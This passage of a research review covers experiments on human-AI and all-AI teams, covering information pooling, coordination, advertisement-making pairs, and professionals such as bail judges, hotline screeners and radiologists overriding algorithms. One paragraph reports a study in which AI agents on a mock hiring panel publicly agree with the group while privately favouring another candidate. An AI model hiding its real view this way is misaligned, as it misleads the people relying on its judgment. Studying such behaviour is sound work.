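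The AI talked more than anyone else but added the least new information. Its messages mostly followed from its own earlier ones. Students in these teams responded to one another less than students in all-human teams did, and they felt less belonging and lower status. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated a conversation.

A student who gets less response from the others may also stop sharing facts, but this experiment does not provide strong evidence of this. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that the experiment had no strong measure of decision quality. The teams with an AI also had one fewer person, which alone changes how people take part. The researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so its dominance may not have caused the students to feel less valued. The experiment tested one unusually talkative AI character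 based on a weak model, and a quieter or better-informed AI might have a different effect.

There is some evidence that the influence is broader. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI changed how people dealt with one another, including the words they shared, what they paid attention to, their common understanding of the task and how close they felt as a group. These effects appeared with AIs of different quality. They don't by themselves show whether a group becomes better or worse at pooling its facts.

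Too much talk can also hurt groups made up entirely of language models. *TeamGym* (2026) tested AI agents that had to make a decision from facts distributed among them. In one arrangement, the agents without any of the key facts received other source material, and the total length of their messages rose from about 371 to 1,396 tokens (words or parts of words) per discussion. The agents with the key facts still wrote only about 204 tokens in total.

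The final decision improved when the researchers first removed the messages from the agents without key facts. Those messages had made the decision worse even though the key facts were still in the record. The harm may have come from the length of the record, distracting or contradictory content, or how the deciding model divided its attention. This result applies to one arrangement, and agents without key facts may be useful in others.

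Language models can also withhold disagreement. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) includes a hidden-profile task in which AI agents act as a hiring panel. Each agent has a shared briefing and some private notes, and every finding about a candidate counts equally. In each round, an agent gives a public answer and decides which notes to disclose. The researchers also ask for its private answer separately, so they can detect when an agent publicly agrees with the group but privately favours another candidate.

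Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself, in which members have to pick out a few important facts from many familiar or irrelevant ones. Groups with no human members also failed, and some human groups overlooked facts from their own colleagues. Human distrust of machines cannot explain either result.

### Coordinating in real time

Even a team that shares its facts well can perform worse if its members have trouble coordinating, which matters most when they have to respond to each other within seconds.

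In *Super Mario Meets AI*, the Nintendo experiment mentioned earlier, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski had 110 pairs of people play 12 rounds. After the sixth round, an AI player replaced one person in some of the pairs. These pairs then performed worse, despite the AI's greater skill, but recovered over the remaining rounds.

This drop could come from losing a familiar partner rather than from playing with a machine. After six rounds, two players may have learned who goes where and when to stay out of each other's way, and any new partner, human or AI, disrupts those habits. To isolate the effect of the AI, researchers need to compare pairs that receive an AI with pairs that receive a new human at the same point.

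Suppose that in the seventh round, pairs who stay together score 20 points, pairs with a new human score 17, and pairs with an AI score 15. Of the 5-point gap between the pairs who stay together and the pairs with an AI, 3 points come from having a new partner and 2 from the partner being a machine. A researcher who compared only those two groups would attribute all 5 points to the AI.

The remaining 2 points could arise because the AI moves in ways people find hard to predict, or because people try less hard when they know it is a machine. Researchers could separate these causes by varying whether the teammate is labeled as a human or an AI, as in the experiments on prejudice.

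The recovery suggests that people were learning to work with a new partner. A fixed dislike of machines would be more likely to persist, as the penalty for disclosed bots did throughout 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. But people also improve at a game with practice, so the recovery should be compared with the unchanged pairs' improvement over the same rounds. If the pairs with an AI caught up, the loss was temporary. In that case, an experiment that ended soon after the replacement would have exaggerated the long-term loss from adding an AI, and one that began with experienced human-AI pairs would not have shown the loss at all.

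Reduced communication may also cause friction. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), members of all-human teams spoke more often and for longer than people in teams with an AI. The gap was clear as the task became harder, when coordination presumably mattered more. In the mixed teams, the AI spoke more than its human teammates, much like the talkative AI in the mountain-rescue experiment.

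The researchers suggest that the mixed teams may have performed worse partly because they communicated less. But the researchers did not vary communication separately, so people may also have said less because their team was already doing badly.

### Pairs making advertisements

Another way to avoid the problem of a replaced partner is to give everyone a new partner from the start. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned people to work with either another person or an AI. The October 2026 version covers 2,234 participants, of whom 1,258 worked with an AI and 976 with another person. Participants had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report.

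Both partners worked on the same screen. They could send messages, edit the text, choose pictures or generate new ones. The AI, based on GPT-4o, could do everything a person could except submit the finished ad. The researchers did not reveal who had an AI partner until afterwards, but about 95 percent of the people who had one guessed correctly.

| | Compared with human-human pairs, human-AI pairs... |
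|---|---|
| Ads per person | Made 50% more |
| Quality of text, on a 7-point scale | Scored 0.32 higher |
| Quality of images, on a 7-point scale | Scored 0.14 lower |
| Variety of text | Produced ads that were more alike |
| Messages per person | Sent 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text per person | Made 73% fewer |

The productivity gain is per person, so one person with an AI produced about three-quarters as many ads as two people working together. This saves a lot of labour, but the AI did not fully replace the second person's output.

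The differences in quality suggest that people and the AI had complementary skills. The AI was good at writing but seemed less able to judge which pictures would appeal to people. Ju and Aral suggest that two people could discuss their preferences and settle on a picture they both liked, while a person working with an AI found this harder.

To find out whether these differences mattered to customers, the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of pair did not differ significantly in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people then spent reading the report. Better text was associated with slightly more clicks and longer reading, but the human-AI pairs' advantage in text was too small to make a detectable difference overall.

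People working with the AI left 58 percent of the writing to it, while people in human-human pairs left an average of 50 percent to their partner. More of their messages were also about the task, and fewer were about building rapport. People who delegated more to the AI produced better text, but their ads were more alike. That similarity may not matter to a company that wants one good ad, but a company that wants many different ideas could lose some of the variety that comes from involving several people.

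In human-human pairs, friendly and personal conversation was associated with producing more ads. In human-AI pairs, it was associated with lower-quality ads, while messages about the task were associated with higher-quality ones. This could mean that people should be more direct with an AI than with a colleague. But participants were randomly assigned only a partner, not a style of communication, so the people who wrote more about the task may have been those who were already better at it.

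This experiment gives little evidence about complementary information. The AI received the same instructions as the person and could see the same workspace, so neither had a private fact to share. The experiment also cannot establish augmentation or synergy, because nobody made ads alone and the AI never worked without a person. *The Cybernetic Teammate* did include people working alone in its field experiment at Procter & Gamble. The 50 percent gain per person could come from the AI's help, from the time two people lose coordinating with each other, or from both.

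## Evidence from workplaces

Many participants described so far worked briefly with an unfamiliar AI, often on a task that was not part of their job. Employees have training, their mistakes have consequences, and they may use the same system for years, so they have more chances to learn when it is wrong. If they still combine information badly, inexperience and low stakes cannot be the whole explanation.

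### Product development at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a 2024 field experiment in which 791 Procter & Gamble employees (776 of whom completed every survey) spent a day developing ideas, such as new products or packaging, for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Each pair had a technical specialist from research and development and a commercial specialist, who worked together online. Participants with AI received an hour's training in a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

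Each person or pair wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full proposal. Expert evaluators scored the proposals for quality without knowing which had involved AI. Participants knew that their business unit leaders would see the best ones.

| | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
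| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

AI clearly helped people who worked alone, and with it their proposals were on average at least as good as those of pairs without AI. Pairs scored 0.15 higher with AI than without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

Among people using AI, adding a colleague raised the average quality of proposals by only 0.02, even though the colleague came from the other side of the business and should have known things the first person didn't. The AI may already have supplied much of that knowledge, or the pairs may have failed to use it. The colleague may still have helped to produce outstanding proposals, since pairs with AI were about twice as likely as individuals with AI to produce one in the top tenth, but this difference falls just short of statistical significance.

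When people worked alone without AI, technical specialists proposed more technical solutions and commercial specialists proposed more market-oriented ones. This difference disappeared when they worked alone with AI. Pairs without AI tended to produce either strongly technical or strongly commercial proposals, which suggests that one partner's perspective often prevailed. Pairs with AI produced more proposals between these extremes.

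This is evidence that AI can help people integrate expertise, at least when the expertise is general enough for a language model to have learned it. A commercial specialist can ask the AI what makes a formula stable, but unless someone enters the result, the AI cannot tell them that a colleague's laboratory tested and rejected that formula last month. The AI also wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences in many proposals, so some of the balance may come from the AI rather than from people combining what they knew. The experiment also cannot establish synergy, because the AI never produced proposals without a person.

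It is also easier to share the work of developing a product idea than to share a decision with one right answer. One partner can supply the chemistry for a proposal and the other the marketing, and the team can drop a weak suggestion without losing much. But a physician who disagrees with an AI about whether a bone is broken usually has to decide which of them is right.

In this experiment, the task closest to such a decision was choosing the best of the five ideas. Pairs without AI chose the idea that evaluators rated highest about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for participants with AI. Choosing at random would succeed 20 percent of the time. The participants with AI still ended up with better ideas because all five of theirs tended to be better. AI therefore improved idea generation and may have weakened people's judgment of the ideas, although participants may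 not have used AI when choosing.

### Why overrides are hard to evaluate

Researchers often can't tell whether professionals improve decisions by overriding an AI, because the decision itself prevents them from seeing what would have happened otherwise. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person. This is the *selective-labels problem*, in which researchers see outcomes only for cases that were decided in a particular way. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail as its example, but the same difficulty arises when doctors test only some patients or agencies investigate only some complaints.

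Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 8 of those released commit misconduct, meaning they miss a court date or are arrested for a new crime. An algorithm allowed to release the same number would choose the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge releases 70 of the algorithm's 80, and 5 of those 70 commit misconduct. The judge jails the other 10 and instead releases 10 defendants with higher scores, whom the algorithm would have jailed, and 3 of them commit misconduct.

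The algorithm's total would have been 5 plus the number of the 10 jailed low-score defendants who would have committed misconduct if released. That total could be anywhere from 5 to 15, so the judge's 8 could be better or worse. If the judge had seen real signs of danger in those 10 people, the total would be near the top of the range. Researchers who assumed that the 10 would have behaved like the low-score defendants the judge released would miss the private information they are looking for.

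The problem also makes it harder for judges to learn from experience, because a judge who jails a harmless defendant never finds out that this was a mistake.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, where judges had received algorithmic risk scores since the mid-2000s. The judges overrode the algorithm in 12 percent of cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of cases where it recommended detention.

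The method relies on cases being assigned to judges almost at random, so that different judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and their cases show how low-score defendants behave when almost none are in jail. Suppose that, in the example's group of 80, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct from 6 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it from 7 percent. If the trend continues, a judge who released the whole group would see it from 8 percent, or about 6 people. The algorithm would then have had about 6 cases of misconduct, compared with the judge's 8.

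Angelova and colleagues made this comparison for every judge, setting the algorithm's release rate to match the judge's. Otherwise a lenient judge could look unskilled just for releasing more people. Without using random assignment, the researchers could say only that between 0 and 98 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

The judges worked in a court that had used risk scores for about a decade. An estimated 90 percent of them did worse when they overrode the scores than they would have by following them. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

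The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a report that contained the algorithm's inputs and other facts, such as whether the defendant was homeless or a court officer had noted signs of mental illness. To test whether the additional information helped, the researchers trained a model to predict judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The model imitates how judges usually respond to those inputs and leaves out anything else that influences them. The skilled judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the other influences helped them, but the less skilled judges did worse than the model of theirs, which means those influences mostly added noise to their decisions.

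Further evidence shows what the noise consisted of. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from court officers, which predict more. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the skilled judges did, and less importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

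So having private information is not enough. Most of these judges had the same reports as their skilled colleagues but could not tell which facts justified an override. The forecasters had a similar problem when they gave a hunch the same weight as a real order. Both groups of judges had served for similar lengths of time, but the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

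The results depend on the trend continuing to a release rate of 100 percent, and on judges trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required. A judge who releases a parent to look after a child may have another goal, rather than misjudging the risk. The researchers found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that other goals explain the whole gap. A court could not easily use the method to decide which judges may override the algorithm, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise.

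Incentives also affect how often judges follow an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges probably did not briefly come to believe that the algorithm was more accurate.

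Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment to compare bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. This result is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges expect from a decision. For example, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone when the algorithm advised it. A judge can therefore follow a recommendation without learning anything from it, just as the freelancers in Almog's experiment rejected good recommendations to avoid looking dependent.

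### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether professionals notice when an algorithm is wrong. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. The fault made the software misread some of those records, often as zero, so some scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been.

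The workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others. They also caught some scores that were too high. Calls with the highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate them. Workers investigated 66 percent of all calls with this label, but only 57 percent of those that should not have had it.

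The workers seem to have used the tool without following it blindly. They avoided copying its errors, and they don't appear to have done so by ignoring the scores completely, because their decisions changed when the county introduced the tool. Among calls whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

To deal with selective labels, De-Arteaga and colleagues used the correct score as their main benchmark, since they could calculate it whether or not anyone had investigated. But that score is only a prediction, so a worker who departs from it may still be right. The researchers also looked at the outcomes of investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15. The agency went on to provide services in more than half of the cases whose displayed score was too low, and in 15 percent of the others. This supports the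 workers' choices, but it covers only the calls they chose to investigate.

The workers could hear the caller's account, which the algorithm never received, and could look up the original records. The fault had in effect made those records complementary information too, because they contained correct entries that the score did not reflect. The study cannot separate the effects of the two sources, so it is stronger evidence that people can correct an algorithm when they can check its inputs than that they use callers' accounts well. The tool was also new, and the workers had learned to assess cases without it. Workers trained with the score from the start might check the records less.

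These results look more encouraging than those for the bail judges, but the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues tested whether overrides improved on an algorithm that was working normally, while De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether workers overrode a faulty algorithm more often when it was wrong. The hotline workers could have done that and still performed worse overall than a correctly functioning algorithm.

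### Randomised trials in public agencies

Researchers can avoid the selective-labels problem by randomizing access to an algorithm and measuring an outcome that is recorded whatever the worker decides. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) did this in a trial of 4,681 cases, with workers deciding which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Hospitals record injuries to children whether or not anyone has investigated the family. They found that access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29 percent.

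The workers also became better at examining complementary information that the algorithm had highlighted. An algorithm can therefore help by directing people's attention to useful information, as well as by making predictions. This could address a weakness of the bail judges, most of whom had useful facts but relied on the wrong ones.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score beside the usual case records directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Both trials compared assisted workers with unaided ones, so they provide good evidence of augmentation in consequential work but not of synergy.

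An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency comes closer to measuring what people add, because it removed a human decision. Managers there normally decide which analyst handles each case. When an algorithm assigned the cases instead, the share completed on time fell by 5 percentage points (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026, *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*). The managers had been using their discretion to match cases to analysts, and may have known things the algorithm did not, such as which analyst had handled a similar case.

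The researchers separately varied whether a case came with a suggested completion date. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, almost as much as automatic assignment had reduced it. A date contains no evidence about whether a company broke the law, so this gain probably came from better coordination rather than better information.

### Radiologists whose AI gave no reasons

Records of overrides show what professionals decided but not what they did when they disagreed with an AI. To study this for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina watched radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital diagnose more than 1,000 cases over ten months. They also conducted 33 interviews.

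In all three departments, radiologists formed their own view before looking at the AI's result. The result conflicted with that view in most of the cases observed and never came with an explanation.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Detailed CT scans, viewable from many angles | Mammograms | One X-ray of the hand |
| AI's result | Circles around suspected nodules | Marks on suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
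| Usual response to a conflict | Examined the area again and often revised the diagnosis | Looked briefly and dismissed the result | Looked at the same images again and seldom changed the answer |

The lung radiologists could not get an explanation from the AI, so they looked for evidence themselves. They zoomed in on the area it had marked, scrolled through neighbouring layers of the scan, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. In one case, the AI marked three areas that a radiologist had not. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The veterinary radiologists in the timing experiment, by contrast, rarely revised a view they had already recorded.

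The breast radiologists could also see which areas the AI had marked, but this was not enough to make them investigate. They each assessed more than 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes per patient, and the AI often marked tissue they had already judged harmless. One radiologist called the AI's output "just another step for me to do".

The bone-age radiologists faced a different obstacle. They compared each X-ray with a textbook that had one standard image per year of age, while the AI gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. They could check such a figure only by looking at the same X-ray and textbook again. The underlying algorithm could have produced a map of the parts of the image that mattered most, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

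Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists examined the AI's results more closely when the results could reduce their uncertainty, when they had time, and when the images gave them more to explore. This fits the earlier hypothesis that people use AI better when they can check its output against evidence. But the three departments studied differed in many ways, and nobody varied these conditions separately.

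The study also cannot show that the breast and bone-age radiologists were wrong to ignore the AI, because the researchers did not have long-term records of patients' health to check whose diagnosis was right. If an AI produces many false alarms, dismissing most of them quickly may be sensible. The observations do show that a hospital can have a person and an AI assess every case without ever combining their information.

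The observations also show that using the AI could slow radiologists down, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are in doubt, but the AI gave one on every case. When it disagreed, even simple cases took longer. Delays could also lead radiologists to work without the AI. When a technical fault kept its results from loading, one lung radiologist messaged and phoned a technician, put the scan aside and started on another case. She eventually returned to the scan and reluctantly wrote her report without the AI.

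### What people say about trusting AI

Interviews and surveys can reveal reasons that records of decisions don't contain. A log would show that a breast radiologist opened the AI's result and left the diagnosis unchanged, but not whether she had examined the marked area and found it harmless or had no time to look. Surveys are most useful when researchers can compare the answers with behaviour, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges' stated priorities and their court records.

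What people say about their trust in AI is weak evidence of how much weight they give it. In the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, attitudes towards AI were similarly positive in all three departments, but only one regularly used the results. The bone-age radiologists had been enthusiastic about their system but seldom changed an answer because of it. The radiologists in the controlled experiment also gave the AI too little weight, although few expressed distrust.

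People can also trust an AI and have good reason not to follow it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a hotline worker may believe a risk score is accurate but decide against an investigation because the agency has just completed one. Conversely, the judges facing re-election followed more recommendations without any sign that they trusted the algorithm more.

Some surveys do find that people who trust AI more also use it more. Grawitch, in *The Judgment Problem Behind AI*, reports that participants who considered an AI trustworthy were more likely to use its recommendations, but notes that this doesn't show whether their trust was justified. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey of 319 knowledge workers, found that those with more confidence in AI put less effort into critical thinking. This could indicate overreliance, but some of the reduction may be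 sensible, as it was for the fact-checkers.

A general trust rating also cannot show what people do in particular cases. Two radiologists might both rate their trust in an AI at four out of five, even though one adopts its answer in most disagreements and the other in almost none.
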